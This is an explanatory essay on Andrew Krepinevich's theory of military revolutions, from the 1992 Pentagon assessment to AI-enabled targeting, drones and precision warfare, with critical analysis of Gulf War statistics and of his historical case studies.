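# Andrew Krepinevich on AI and autonomy as a military revolution

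## What Krepinevich means by a military revolution

Andrew F. Krepinevich Jr. is an American defence analyst who mainly studies how new technology changes war. He argues that it does so only when armed forces also change how they fight and how they organise themselves. When the technology and these changes together make forces far more effective, he calls the result a military revolution. In *The Origins of Victory* (2023) he applied the idea to artificial intelligence (AI), autonomous weapons and other emerging technologies. The idea is some thirty years older than the book and goes back to a Pentagon study prompted by Soviet military theory.

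Krepinevich served in the US Army from 1972 to 1993. During that time he earned a Harvard doctorate with a thesis on the Army in Vietnam, subtitled "a case study in organizational failure", and he remained interested in organisations. Near the end of his service he worked for Andrew Marshall, who ran the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's staff for long-range comparison of rival militaries. From 1993 to 2016 he was president of the think tank now called the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA). Gordon Adams founded it in 1983 as the Defense Budget Project, though some accounts call Krepinevich the founder. Krepinevich later joined the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank.

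### A Soviet idea and an American question

Krepinevich (2002) published *The Military-Technical Revolution*, the Pentagon assessment of July 1992, with a foreword in which Marshall recounted the study's history. In the mid-to-late 1970s, Marshall's office noticed Soviet officers writing about a coming break in the character of war. Oddly, the United States was building the technology while Soviet theorists were working out what it would mean.

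Soviet thinking centred on the reconnaissance-strike complex, in which sensors find targets, a network processes the data and passes it on, and accurate long-range weapons fire as quickly as possible. The Soviets concluded that a force able to strike all over an enemy's territory at once would not need to beat the enemy's army before reaching the important targets. Conventional weapons could then do some of what only nuclear weapons had been able to do. Defenders would also get less warning, which would make striking first more attractive. Marshall's office saw Soviet anxiety about these complexes as an opportunity, and concluded that further American investment in them would usefully deepen that anxiety.

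Marshall wanted to know whether the Soviet theorists were right, and the Gulf War made the question pressing. On 24 January 1991, in the first days of the air campaign, he and Krepinevich discussed how they would recognise a new "blitzkrieg" if they saw one. Krepinevich led and wrote the assessment, which formally began that August and made little use of classified information. Marshall's office convened panels of experts, who reached what Marshall described as an apparent consensus that the Soviet theorists were right.

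This support is weaker than it may sound, because the panels were judging a view that their convener, Marshall, already held. A working group he co-chaired in the mid-1980s had named major change in warfare as a likely development of the next twenty years. Marshall described the subject matter as speculation. For evidence, the panels could draw on history, mostly that of the 1920s and 1930s. Still, the study was influential. CSBA's *Precision Strike* credits Marshall's office with starting the American debate of the early 1990s.

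The term for this idea changed twice. The original, "military-technical revolution", came from Soviet writing, but Krepinevich and Marshall's circle found that some readers took it to mean a revolution only in technology. They switched to "revolution in military affairs" (RMA), also a Soviet term. Krepinevich later settled on "military revolution", which matched historians' usage and had no Soviet associations.

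### Four elements, and France in 1940

*Cavalry to Computer* (Krepinevich, 1994) defines a military revolution as what happens when new technologies enter a significant number of military systems and combine with new operational concepts and organisational adaptation to fundamentally change the character of conflict. The combination must also produce a dramatic gain in effectiveness, "often an order of magnitude or greater".

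Krepinevich holds that a military revolution requires four elements: technological change, systems development, operational innovation and organisational adaptation. For the tank, technological change provides the engine and the radio, and systems development combines them in a working vehicle. Operational innovation is a plan for how forces will use such tanks to win a campaign, and organisational adaptation provides the units, commanders and careers needed to carry it out.

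Krepinevich's standard illustration is the fall of France in 1940. Both the French and the Germans had tanks, aircraft and radios. The Germans combined theirs in a new way of fighting, in which armoured formations with air support broke through the enemy line and opened the way for the ordinary infantry and artillery behind them. Only part of the German army had to change for this to work; most divisions were not panzer divisions. The French fitted the same kinds of equipment into their existing methods and were ready, as he put it, "to wage World War I more effectively".

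France lacked both the concept and the organisation, however, so its case cannot show that each was necessary. Britain is a better test. British strategists such as J. F. C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart had described the new kind of war before the Germans practised it, and Britain had helped pioneer the tank, but the British Army did not reorganise itself around the idea. Britain therefore had three of the four elements, and it did not develop a blitzkrieg of its own. Krepinevich concedes that other factors were involved. After the losses of 1914–18 the British did not want to send a large army to the Continent, whereas Germany could hardly avoid a land war. Britain's case is therefore weak evidence about what a country needs to develop such a capability, because Britain did not want it.

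A military revolution can take decades. The shift from sail and wood to steel battleships took about half a century. Krepinevich answers the objection that such slow change is really evolution by comparing it to water, which cools gradually but turns to ice at 32 degrees Fahrenheit. The revolutionary moment comes when soldiers recognise that their old ideas about what makes a force effective no longer hold.

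If a revolution changes how effectiveness is measured, this reply leaves unclear which measure should show the tenfold gain. Between the wars, the US Navy judged carriers by how many aircraft sorties they could generate, while the Royal Navy cared more about detection and warning for its battleships. An American carrier of 1940 might look revolutionary by the US Navy's standard and merely useful by the Royal Navy's. In practice, Krepinevich picks the standard that the next war proved right, which is reasonable for a historian but not much help to anyone trying to judge a change while it is still under way.

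### Ten revolutions and four kinds of competition

By this definition, Krepinevich counts as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century. The earliest is the Infantry Revolution, when Swiss pikemen at Laupen (1339) and English archers at Crécy (1346) showed that foot soldiers could defeat heavy cavalry. The six-foot yew longbow mattered, and so did the English practice of combining archers with dismounted men-at-arms. Later revolutions include gunpowder artillery, the sailing warship with heavy guns, Napoleon's wars, the railway and the rifle, the mechanised and carrier warfare of the interwar years, and nuclear weapons.

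The artillery case shows that a technology can exist long before the other elements of a military revolution are in place. Roger Bacon's recipe for gunpowder dates from 1267, and cannon appeared on European battlefields in numbers about sixty years later. Besieged cities began to surrender in large numbers because guns had wrecked their defences only in the 1420s. By then founders had learned to make longer barrels and cheaper iron, and armies went on to organise siege trains. The tenfold criterion also comes closest to a measurement in this case, because one Italian observer remarked that guns now did in hours what had taken days. Most of the ten revolutions have no figure at all, and for those "order of magnitude" is a loose way of saying "very large".

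Who profits from a revolution is a separate matter, and the 1992 assessment distinguishes four patterns:

- Everyone may be slow. In the American Civil War both sides had rifled weapons, and both kept sending men forward in Napoleonic formations until the slaughter taught them to dig in.
- One competitor may get there alone, as Germany did on land between 1939 and 1942.
- Several may get there together. The United States and Japan both built carrier fleets, so neither dominated the sea as Germany for a time dominated the land.
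- The payoff may be so obvious that everyone able to compete starts at once, as happened with nuclear weapons.

The Civil War fits the definition awkwardly. The character of war was changing, but for years neither army had the concepts or organisation to benefit, so the great gain in effectiveness had yet to arrive. Perhaps a revolution can be under way before anybody has completed it, which is how Krepinevich came to see the Gulf War.

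### How big was the gain in 1991?

The Gulf War provides figures for testing the tenfold criterion. The historian Richard Overy (2024), reviewing the 2023 book in *Military Innovation on the Global Stage*, reports that, according to Krepinevich, guided weapons made up only 10 per cent of the American missiles and bombs in 1991 but did some 85 per cent of the damage.

If both figures are right, guided weapons did 8.5 times their proportional share of the damage (0.85 ÷ 0.10), while unguided weapons did about a sixth of theirs (0.15 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.17). The average guided munition therefore did roughly fifty times as much damage as the average unguided one.

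That is far more than tenfold, but it describes a munition, and the definition concerns armed forces. The right comparison for the force is between the mixed arsenal of 1991 and the same number of munitions, all unguided. On the same figures, the mixed arsenal did about six times as much damage (1 ÷ 0.17), which is less than an order of magnitude. Overy reports that the guided share had reached 60 per cent by the 2003 war against Iraq. If every guided weapon had stayed as productive as in 1991, the multiple would have risen to about 31. It was probably lower, since the best targets are hit first. But the arithmetic suggests why a military could own revolutionary weapons in 1991 without yet being a revolutionary force.

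The 10 per cent figure for the guided share is a little high. *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a study of the air campaign by the General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, puts the share at 7.6 per cent of some 227,000 munitions. Krepinevich himself gives 7 per cent of bombs in *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Using 7.6 per cent raises the ratio to 69.

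GAO's evaluation does not support the 85 per cent figure for damage. GAO concluded that for most targets nobody could tell which weapon had caused which effect. Several types of aircraft had often dropped several types of bomb on the same aiming point before anyone assessed the result, and wartime damage assessments covered only 357 of the 862 strategic targets in the analysis. GAO did establish that guided weapons accounted for about 84 per cent of the money spent on munitions. The damage figure may have started as this cost figure, but that is only a guess based on how close the two numbers are.

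Based on GAO's totals, the average guided munition cost about 64 times as much as the average unguided one. If it really did 69 times as much damage, the two kinds did nearly equal damage per dollar of munitions. This comparison leaves out aircraft, fuel and crews, where precision may save a good deal because fewer sorties can do the job.

The ratio also doesn't account for the choice of targets. Pilots used guided bombs against small, hard targets such as bunkers, aircraft shelters and armoured vehicles, and unguided bombs against ammunition depots and troop positions spread over a wide area. There is no common unit for measuring damage to such different targets. Commanders also kept most aircraft at medium or high altitude to protect them, which reduced accuracy, especially for unguided bombs. The two kinds of bomb were often used on the same targets. The strategic targets that GAO rated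 as successfully attacked had received an average of 11 tons of guided munitions and 44 tons of unguided ones. The desert was open, the coalition had nearly six months to prepare, and the Iraqis made little use of electronic countermeasures.

Guided bombs do have an advantage per weapon, but its size in 1991 is unknown. Analysts could separate the effects of guided and unguided bombs for only a small number of bridges, where it took substantially more unguided bombs to achieve the same result. GAO also concluded more broadly that costlier aircraft and weapons had not clearly outperformed cheaper ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* (1996), an angry reply from the Air Force's supporters, called the auditors' conclusions just about the worst military advice imaginable.

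Krepinevich's own case does not depend on the ratio. In 1992 he thought the revolution had arrived operationally "at least in part" in the Gulf. Two years later he was stricter. American operations there did not meet the historical criteria, he wrote in The National Interest's *Cavalry to Computer*, because they showed no dramatic change of doctrine and no major new organisations. American aircraft had dropped some nine thousand laser-guided bombs on Southeast Asia in the 1972 Linebacker operations, about as many as in 1991. (GAO's count for 1991 is 9,271, so this comparison holds up.)

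Krepinevich compared the Gulf War to the battle of Cambrai in November 1917, where nearly five hundred British tanks broke the German line within hours but the British had no plan for what to do next. By that analogy, the United States in the early 1990s was at a stage like the early 1920s, with the real change still ahead. His 1992 assessment dwells on the failure to find Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, poor damage assessment and commanders overloaded with irrelevant information. This is hard to reconcile with Andrew Cockburn's description of the assessment as "celebratory" in his London Review of Books piece on *The Origins of Victory*.

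### The forecasts of 1992

Krepinevich expected that if missiles could destroy whatever sensors could find, war would become a competition between "hiders" and "finders". He thought the opening struggle would be over information, with each side trying to locate the enemy's vital assets while concealing its own. The winner could then stay out of close combat and fire from a distance. Weapons suited to such a war would be small, stealthy and mobile, and would give up some armour for speed. They would also depend on networks and be more automated to save time.

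To Krepinevich, other weapons looked like "sunset systems". He expected tanks to move from the centre of land warfare to a supporting role, screening the long-range weapons that would do most of the killing. Unmanned aircraft and cruise missiles would take over many tasks from manned aircraft, especially the opening strikes. Large surface ships would be easy to find and sink, and he imagined warships becoming missile barges, some of them underwater. Large satellites had the same weakness, so greater numbers of smaller ones would have to replace them.

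Krepinevich qualified his argument in several ways. He expected the transition to last ten to twenty years or longer, and he saw no need for major near-term changes in defence policy. The United States could keep its existing weapons for a while, because it had no equal and anything it bought in a hurry would soon be out of date. Tanks would still be needed to take and hold ground. Israel could not give up space on the Golan Heights to fight at long range, and enemies elsewhere would try to "hug" American forces so closely that long-range fire would be useless. A weaker state might avoid the contest by mixing older missiles with terrorism, hiding its forces among civilians and dragging the war out.

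These cautions are sensible, but they make the forecasts hard to judge. The 1992 text's forecast of a declining role for the tank is compatible with almost any war in which tanks are used and some are destroyed. Overy, for example, describes Russia's war in Ukraine as a slogging match of infantry, artillery and tanks but also remarks on how vulnerable the tanks have been, and both observations fit the forecast.

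The assessment comes closest to artificial intelligence, a term it never uses, when it discusses unmanned aircraft, automated detection and engagement, and munitions that circle until a sensor gives them a target. Krepinevich warned that in a war between equals, fear of losing the information contest could push both sides into a "hair-trigger" posture, with automated forces ready to fire on little warning.

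The Soviet theorists had placed robotics, along with lasers and particle beams, in a second stage of the same revolution. Krepinevich grouped it with biotechnology and directed energy as something that might intrude on the current revolution or even supersede it. The difference matters for AI because in a second stage the reconnaissance-strike complex would remain, with machines doing more of the work inside it, whereas a successor would replace it with another way of fighting. Three decades later, in Overy's reading, Krepinevich had still not made it quite clear whether he considered AI and the other new technologies a second stage or a successor.

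## What AI and autonomy do in precision warfare

Whether AI is part of the precision revolution or its successor depends on what it would do in a war between two well-armed powers. Krepinevich calls the conditions of such a war the mature precision-warfare regime, which begins once at least two major powers have reconnaissance-strike complexes. At a December 2023 congressional hearing, printed as the House Armed Services Committee's *Back to the Future* (2024), he said that China had caught up with the United States. In *Targeting Victory in a Time of Change*, a review of the book for Diplomatic Courier, Joshua Huminski adds Russia, "arguably to a lesser degree".

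### When both sides can find and hit

Krepinevich (2014) worked out this logic for war at sea in *Maritime Warfare in a Mature Precision-Strike Regime*, nine years before *The Origins of Victory*. Each side covers its own coast with sensors and missiles that reach hundreds of miles out. Sending surface ships close to the enemy's shore will probably lead to unacceptable losses, at least early in the war. Farther out, the two networks overlap in what he calls a no man's land, where neither side can safely keep ships. According to course notes written for a seminar at the US Air Force's School of Advanced Air and Space Studies, the book puts the width of this area at hundreds or thousands of miles.

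Krepinevich told Breaking Defense that the oceans might shrink to "Mediterranean size". He was referring to the Second World War, when land-based bombers easily found and ravaged both sides' ships in the Mediterranean. Armies are less exposed than ships because, as the Hoover Institution's *Surveillance and Reconnaissance* points out, they can often shield themselves with terrain, which the open sea lacks.

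A fleet in these conditions would spend most of its time outside the danger area, dash in to launch its missiles and then leave. Aircraft carriers hold most of the American fleet's striking power, but some missiles already outrange their aircraft. Supply ships cannot always avoid the danger area, so a country that can feed and fuel itself could sustain a long war, while one that depends on imports would need a short war or large stockpiles.

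Scouting decides who can move. Guided weapons are accurate at any distance, but long-range sensors and missiles are expensive, so even a great power will have few that can find and hit a moving ship far out at sea. If one side destroys or blinds the other's scouts, its own ships can enter the no man's land, but it is hard to be sure the attack has worked. Krepinevich warns that an enemy may try to lure ships into an ambush by pretending to have lost its scouting, and this is easiest after a cyber or electronic attack, which leaves no wreckage to photograph.

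Satellites and networks become early targets for the same reason. Satellites find targets, carry messages and provide navigation, and they are hard to protect. Overy notes that China has rehearsed attacks on satellites for some years, and thinks losing them would disable American forces in the Western Pacific "at a stroke". Nobody has tried such attacks in a major war. No two major naval powers have fought each other since 1945, and Krepinevich admits the evidence from smaller conflicts since may mislead as much as it helps.

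According to the book, China plans to attack the enemy's system more than its individual ships and aircraft. Chinese officers call this systems-destruction warfare. It means striking sensors, command posts, supply and long-range weapons so that the remaining forces cannot fight together. The main theatre is the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines. According to the course notes, the Chinese military expects AI to bring a further stage, "intelligentized" warfare, in which the contest between systems becomes a contest between algorithms. Krepinevich draws here on Chinese strategy documents, which show what Chinese officers want to be able to do more clearly than whether they can do it.

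Mark Gunzinger, a retired Air Force colonel who testified alongside Krepinevich, said that American and allied bases along the island chain were neither hardened nor properly defended, while China had hardened its own bases and had decoys ready. The same missile would therefore do more damage to an American or allied base than to a Chinese one.

Krepinevich sees several ways to restore offensive movement:

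- Win the scouting contest, then move while the enemy is blind.
- Make the enemy use up its scarce long-range missiles. Armour and damage control, which navies have neglected, could help, because a ship that takes four missiles to sink drains the stock faster than a ship that takes one.
- Accept attrition, either quickly by direct attack or slowly by cutting off the enemy's seaborne trade.
- Widen the war to other regions, an option that appears in the book's list.

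Only the first could be nearly as fast as the 1991 Gulf campaign, and it depends on accurate damage assessment, which was one of the weakest parts of that campaign. The others lead to a long war, or at least risk one.

### What AI would do

The complex gathers more pictures, radar returns and radio signals than analysts can examine. AI can reduce these to a short list of likely targets and their positions. The book's examples include Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to apply machine learning to this kind of work. Sean Durns recounts in the Washington Free Beacon's *In a War Against China, America Could Be the Underdog* that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan saw Maven in 2017 and concluded that the Pentagon should never again buy a weapon without AI in it.

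Because real targets are rare, even accurate software can flag more false targets than real ones. Suppose an enemy has 100 missile launchers among 100,000 vehicles, and the software classifies launchers and ordinary vehicles correctly 99 per cent of the time. It will find 99 of the launchers but also label 999 ordinary vehicles as launchers, so about ten of every eleven vehicles it labels as launchers will be ordinary ones. Human analysts can remove many of these mistakes, but that takes time. These numbers are invented, and real error rates could be better or much worse. An essay carried by The Republic of Agora (2025) argues that the Pentagon does not appear to be developing the tools to assess the accuracy of its military AI, let alone predict it.

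An enemy will also try to cause errors, for example by building decoys or by breaking into the network and altering data before the software reads it. The course notes list data corruption and "artificial stupidity" among the book's main concerns about AI. A person may notice that corrupted data looks odd, but software that hasn't been exposed to the trick before may report the false target with high confidence.

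AI could also shorten the time from detection to strike. Given the target's position and the state of friendly weapons, it proposes which weapon to use against the target. A commander approves the proposal, unless the system is automated and needs no approval. A launcher that drives off at 30 miles per hour can be anywhere within about 20 square miles after five minutes and about 700 square miles after half an hour, because the search area grows with the square of the delay.

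However, AI speeds up only the thinking. If a cruise missile needs an hour to arrive, cutting half an hour of staff work to one minute reduces the total from 90 minutes to 61, and the target launcher has still left by then. In 2014, Krepinevich proposed arming the scouts themselves or using ballistic missiles, which fly much faster than aircraft. With a faster weapon, the minutes that AI saves begin to matter, but saving them also leaves people less time to catch mistakes.

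At the 2023 hearing, Krepinevich discussed AI in relation to defence and human exhaustion. Representative Morgan Luttrell had said he knew of no AI computer that had ever been shot at. Krepinevich replied that the crew of an air defence battery or a carrier group must decide which incoming missiles to stop first, and that after ten or twenty minutes of sustained attack a human mind "starts to go to Jell-O". He thought the same happened to pilots after about eight hours on flights from the Persian Gulf to Afghanistan, and that a drone with AI might be the answer.

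He also mentioned that Israel can use algorithms to predict which rockets will hit somewhere important and which will land on empty ground. This saves interceptors only because many of the rockets are inaccurate. If Hezbollah or Hamas acquired guided rockets, as he feared, Israel would have to intercept nearly all of them, and the algorithms would save few interceptors.

In a review for the Journal of Aerospace & Security Studies, Shah Muhammad (2024) highlights the book's suggestion that AI-enabled swarms could combine scouting, command and strike in a reconnaissance-strike complex. Each drone shares what its sensors detect, and the software sends some drones to search and others to attack. The swarm then relies less on a distant headquarters, but it still relies on the links between the drones, which an enemy can jam. If all the drones run the same software, a decoy that fools one will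 probably fool the rest.

In cyber operations, AI would use information about networks and their users to produce malicious software or convincing fake messages. Krepinevich told the subcommittee that such messages would become much easier to generate and asked whether AI would strengthen the defences as well. In 2014 he had written that deleting or corrupting the enemy's scouting data "could prove decisive". If so, cyber attack directly threatens all the other uses of AI, since each needs reliable data. However, the attacker may not know whether the enemy has believed the false data, has found the intrusion or is feeding false results back.

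In all these failures, the system still pursues the goal its operators set. An AI system that acted against their intentions would be a different danger, and Krepinevich did not raise it at the hearing. In his 2014 study, he foresaw robots that could conduct complex operations without human control, but he listed them among the advances that made future war hard to predict. He came closest to a warning in the 1992 passage about automated forces on a hair trigger. In that scenario the machines work as designed, but two of them, each built to fire first, may still start a battle that neither government wants.

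### The last stage or a new revolution?

Krepinevich's language in 2023 leans towards a new military revolution. At the hearing he named two separate sources of disruption. One was the return of great-power competition, in which China has ended the American monopoly on precision warfare. The other was the broad advance of military technologies, including AI, drones, quantum computing and directed energy. He said these technologies offered militaries a chance to operate in "very different and far more effective ways", which is close to his definition of a military revolution. The Hudson Institute, announcing a talk on the book that July, wrote of the prospect of "another disruptive shift in war's character".

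Overy found the book unclear on this point, and other readers have interpreted it differently. The New York Journal of Books took the book's thesis to be that the precision regime has reached its limit and is losing its dominance. The course notes describe a successor regime that may be emerging and would overlap with the current one. Such an overlap would explain some of the confusion. Carriers and battleships, for example, sailed together for two decades, and an observer in 1930 could have seen the carrier as either a better scout for the battleships or their replacement.

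The book's main claim about AI is that it matters most in combination with other technologies. According to the notes, Krepinevich pairs AI with swarms, cyber operations and quantum computing, and he thinks the order in which technologies mature may decide whether attack or defence benefits. For example, attackers gain if cheap swarms arrive before good laser defences, but the swarms may achieve little if the lasers come first. This is a sensible reason not to make a firm prediction, but it also means that one can credit almost any outcome to some combination, including one in which AI plays a small part.

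The last-stage reading is stronger on the evidence of what AI has done so far. AI sorts data, matches weapons to targets and ranks incoming missiles faster, but the reconnaissance-strike complex already did these jobs. Even the AI-driven complex that Muhammad describes is still a reconnaissance-strike complex. Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *President's Inbox Recap*, likewise calls the arrival of AI in the military an evolution more than a revolution. The successor reading would hold only if militaries started winning in a way that does not depend on finding and hitting targets better than the enemy does. The Chinese idea of a contest between algorithms, which is still a forecast, might be such a way.

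### Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Krepinevich made these statements in 2023 or earlier, and Muhammad complains that the book does not deal with the war in Ukraine. Overy raises the most serious objection from recent wars. Krepinevich stresses speed and surprise, but Overy finds neither in Ukraine or Gaza. Many Russian drones missed, the ruins of Mariupol hardly looked like precision warfare, and some 44,000 people had died in Gaza and Lebanon by late 2024, when he wrote. Neither Russia nor Israel had won what he would call an unequivocal victory.

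Krepinevich has a good reply on Ukraine, which is that war in a mature precision regime ought to be slow. The quick victory of 1991 came when only one side could find and hit targets at long range. When both sides can, neither can gather or move forces safely, and the front hardens into a no man's land. On this view, Ukraine looks like a narrower, land version of what he had described at sea. War on the Rocks has published an argument that small drones are a military revolution of their own because they give infantry squads surveillance and precise strikes. When asked about Ukraine at the hearing, Krepinevich mentioned drones but focused on Russia's defences, which held up against modern weapons because they contained enormous numbers of land mines.

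Mines are a problem for the reply, because they stop an army whether or not anybody has found it, and the trench warfare of 1916 was slow without any guided weapons. The opening of the war is also hard to square with it. Friedman (2024), in *Reconnaissance Strike Tactics*, accepts that a precision regime has matured, but points out that Russia invaded with more advanced weapons, more modern doctrine and larger forces, and that the Ukrainians outmatched it with better tactics. Arthur Herman, another witness at the 2023 hearing, found it remarkable that Russia had then kept the war going for nearly two years with one of the least innovative arms industries among the major powers. If fast wars confirm the precision revolution and slow wars confirm its maturity, the speed of a war can never count against the theory. A fairer test is whether the side that wins the scouting contest can then advance.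 If it usually cannot, and the side with more men and shells wins anyway, Krepinevich has overrated scouting.

The theory needs a different defence against the example of Gaza, because only one side there had a reconnaissance-strike complex. Huminski notes that the book confines itself mainly to conventional war between states, and in 1992 Krepinevich had already expected weaker enemies to hide among civilians and drag wars out. Precision also describes how close a weapon lands to its aiming point, not how many aiming points a commander chooses or how many people are near them. These arguments protect the theory from the objection but make it less useful for the wars that advanced militaries most often fight.

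The 2026 war on Iran comes closest to a test of AI itself. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets, according to an account republished by Ubirata Online, and used AI to combine intelligence, help rank targets and assemble strike packages, the groups of aircraft and weapons sent on a mission. These are the first two roles described above, carried out on a large scale. The count shows that the United States could find and attack many targets, but not how many of them mattered, how many were the right ones or how much of the total was due to AI.

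Scharre (2026) concludes from the same war that affordable drones and AI let smaller states and armed groups strike American forces in the rear, and he expects no lasting American lead in either technology. This supports Krepinevich's long-standing prediction that the United States would lose its monopoly on precision warfare. But Krepinevich also thought in 2014 that the cost of range would limit the most demanding long-range strikes to first-rank powers. Cheap drones weaken that argument when the targets are bases or other fixed sites. It may still be right for ships moving far out at sea, because finding them takes an expensive scouting network.

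Of the 1992 forecasts, the growing use of unmanned aircraft has the best support, although Krepinevich expected them to take over tasks from manned aircraft and did not foresee every infantry squad having its own. His preference for many small satellites over a few large ones also looks right, and the Starlink network is among the book's examples. Large warships have proved vulnerable close to shore. In April 2022 Ukraine, with hardly any navy, sank the Russian cruiser Moskva with missiles fired from land. The forecast that the winner could stay out of close combat has done badly in Ukraine, where infantry still has to take and hold the ground. Tank losses have been heavy, but armies keep using tanks, and Huminski thinks commentators on Ukraine greatly exaggerated their obsolescence. The warning about automated forces on a hair trigger remains untested, because no two powers with full reconnaissance-strike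 complexes have fought each other.

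## How a military turns new technology into advantage

Several countries can buy AI and drones, so owning them will not put any one country far ahead. In the second half of *The Origins of Victory*, Krepinevich asks why some militaries get far more out of new technology than rivals that could have had it too. He thinks being first matters a great deal, and the Washington Free Beacon quotes his line that "Silver medals are not awarded to those who come in second." He compares four militaries that mastered a new way of fighting early and looks for what they had in common.

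### From a problem to a new way of fighting

Krepinevich told the House Armed Services Committee in 2023 that all four militaries had a guiding vision of what war would look like once the change was complete. His other conditions, including one on hedging that appears in the course notes on the book, are roughly these:

1. Name a specific military problem. Money and attention are limited, so leaders must decide which threat matters most.
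2. Form an operational concept, a plan for how forces will solve that problem.
3. Test the concept in large, demanding exercises that can show it to be wrong.
4. Change how the military measures effectiveness, because the old measures favour the old way of fighting.
5. Keep the reformers in post. The change usually takes a decade or more, while senior officers typically stay two to four years.
6. Hedge by trying several designs before buying any of them in bulk.
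7. Move faster than rivals, both in building new forces and in correcting mistakes.

Each step depends on the one before it. A military can't tell whether an exercise has succeeded unless it has stated the problem it is trying to solve, and it has no grounds for giving up the old measures without honest exercises. Some branches will defend those measures, because every branch prefers the one that makes it look good. Krepinevich's example is the US Army's cavalry in the 1930s, which argued that horses could do the job as well as tanks, even though it carried the horses on trucks in some field exercises.

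### Three of the cases

Admiral Jackie Fisher led the Royal Navy in the first decade of the twentieth century. Britain had relied on close blockade, keeping warships just outside enemy ports, but French torpedo boats and submarines were making that too dangerous. French cruisers also threatened British trade, and Germany was building a battle fleet. Fisher assigned submarines and destroyers to guard home waters and built fast battle cruisers that could take orders by wireless. He also moved towards blockading from a distance, and Britain kept its lead at sea.

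Fisher also liked to let a rival commit itself first. In *Guest Book Review*, Graham Todd (2024), a retired Air Force lawyer who reviewed the book, quotes Fisher's advice to wait until the other side's ships are under construction and then "plunge with a design 50 percent better". Krepinevich calls this the second-move advantage. The British had used it earlier, when they let France adopt steam propulsion and ironclads first and then outbuilt the French.

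After 1918, German officers had to work out how to get an army moving again following four years of trench warfare. They wanted tanks with enough speed and range to get far behind the enemy's trenches before he could form a new line, and accepted thinner armour and weaker guns in exchange. Germany later used this approach to defeat France in six weeks.

After heavy losses in Vietnam, the US Air Force needed a way to defeat dense air defences that linked radars, missiles and guns. It trained crews against realistic opponents in exercises called Red Flag and combined stealth aircraft, guided bombs and airborne radar in a plan to break the enemy's defences first. The central figure in this effort was General Bill Creech, who ran Tactical Air Command for six years. Todd notes that the Air Force stopped counting the aircraft in a strike and began counting the weapons it could put on target. Iraq's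 air defences collapsed when the US-led coalition attacked in 1991.

Buster Glosson, who directed the planning of that air campaign, said two F-117s could do with four bombs what two raids by 300 B-17s could not do with 3,000. But the B-17 raids took place in 1943, so the 750-to-one ratio also reflects nearly half a century of improvements in electronics. It is little evidence of what the reforms themselves achieved.

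### The aircraft carrier, step by step

The steps are easiest to see in the American carrier case. After the First World War, the US Navy still organised itself around battleships and used aircraft to scout and to report where the battleships' shells were falling. But in a war with Japan, the fleet would have to cross the Pacific and fight far from home. It would need to find the enemy first and, if possible, hit him from beyond the range of any gun.

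The Navy developed the concept slowly, beginning with war games at the Naval War College, where officers played out carrier battles when the Navy had hardly any carriers. Joseph Reeves then used the first carrier, the *Langley*, to work out how to operate large numbers of aircraft from a deck. The Navy tested its ideas with real ships in annual exercises called fleet problems. In one, the carrier *Saratoga* carried out a mock raid on the Panama Canal, which suggested that a carrier could do more than support the battleships.

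This work changed what the Navy valued. A carrier looks useless when judged by weight of broadside, the usual measure for a battleship, but formidable when judged by its range and the number of aircraft it can launch. Admiral William Moffett headed the Bureau of Aeronautics for twelve years, long enough to turn such findings into aircraft and aviation careers. With ordinary tours of two to four years, the bureau would have had three to six chiefs in that time.

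The Navy did not know which kind of carrier it needed, so it built small, medium and large ones. It was equally unsure how aircraft should attack ships, so it developed level bombers, dive bombers and torpedo bombers. When the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, the Navy converted two unfinished battle cruisers into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which gave it another, unplanned hedge.

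Even Pearl Harbor did not convince everyone of the value of carrier aviation. At the Coral Sea in May 1942, two fleets fought without their ships seeing each other, and a month later, at Midway, dive bombers destroyed the Japanese carriers. A navy that had relied entirely on level bombers would have done worse. American shipyards then outbuilt Japan's, while the fleet learned to direct its fighters by radar and carry its supplies with it.

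The best evidence for Krepinevich's argument is that the Navy learned something new from its exercises and changed what it bought as a result. This is more persuasive than the fact that the Navy held exercises and later won.

### What can four successes prove?

Reviewers liked the history. Huminski, in Diplomatic Courier, calls it by far the strongest part of the book. The New York Journal of Books praises Krepinevich for avoiding sweeping conclusions, though the book's subtitle makes a sweeping claim about what determines the fates of great powers. Overy thinks Krepinevich explores the cases well but finds them of limited use for understanding the present revolution.

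Overy also doubts that the innovations achieved as much as the theory requires. Neither side won decisively at Jutland in 1916, the main test of Fisher's battleships. This weakens the theory less than it seems to, because Britain's distant blockade only had to keep the German fleet from breaking out, and the fleet did not break out. But keeping a naval lead falls far short of the tenfold gain in Krepinevich's definition of a military revolution.

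Overy says Germany's lead in mechanised warfare was short. By the end of the war the Allies fought in much the same way, with far more tanks and aircraft. Krepinevich can answer that a short lead may be enough, since France was out of the war before anyone had copied Germany's methods. He accepts that the same methods failed against Britain, which was behind the Channel, and in the vast spaces of the Soviet Union.

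Japan had carriers too, which makes the American advantage harder to explain. Overy writes that the Americans imitated the Japanese. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) writes that both navies had advanced carriers and aircraft, and that the Americans won a decisive advantage by organising and using them better. These accounts cannot both be the main explanation. If Overy is right, the United States won largely because it built more, and he cites Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* for the point that success takes large numbers as well as invention.

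Krepinevich includes industrial speed among his conditions, so an advantage in numbers does not refute his argument. But it makes it hard to tell how much the other six conditions contributed, because a country with enough shipyards might have won with a mediocre concept.

The book also has a selection problem, which the course notes call its biggest blind spot. Suppose twenty militaries had long-serving reformers and only four succeeded. All four successes would have had a long-serving reformer, yet four out of five militaries with one would have failed. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has done the count.) Testing whether long tenure helps would require looking at reformers who stayed for a decade and achieved nothing, and at militaries that changed quickly under a series of short-term chiefs.

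Krepinevich discusses failures mostly to contrast them with successes. His favourite example is France in the 1930s, which kept to its old methods. But Overy's account of the period shows that France had correctly identified Germany as its main threat, so it also needed the right concept. In 1935 an observer would have struggled to say whose concept was right. The conditions are more useful for identifying a military that is not trying to exploit new technology than for choosing between two that are.

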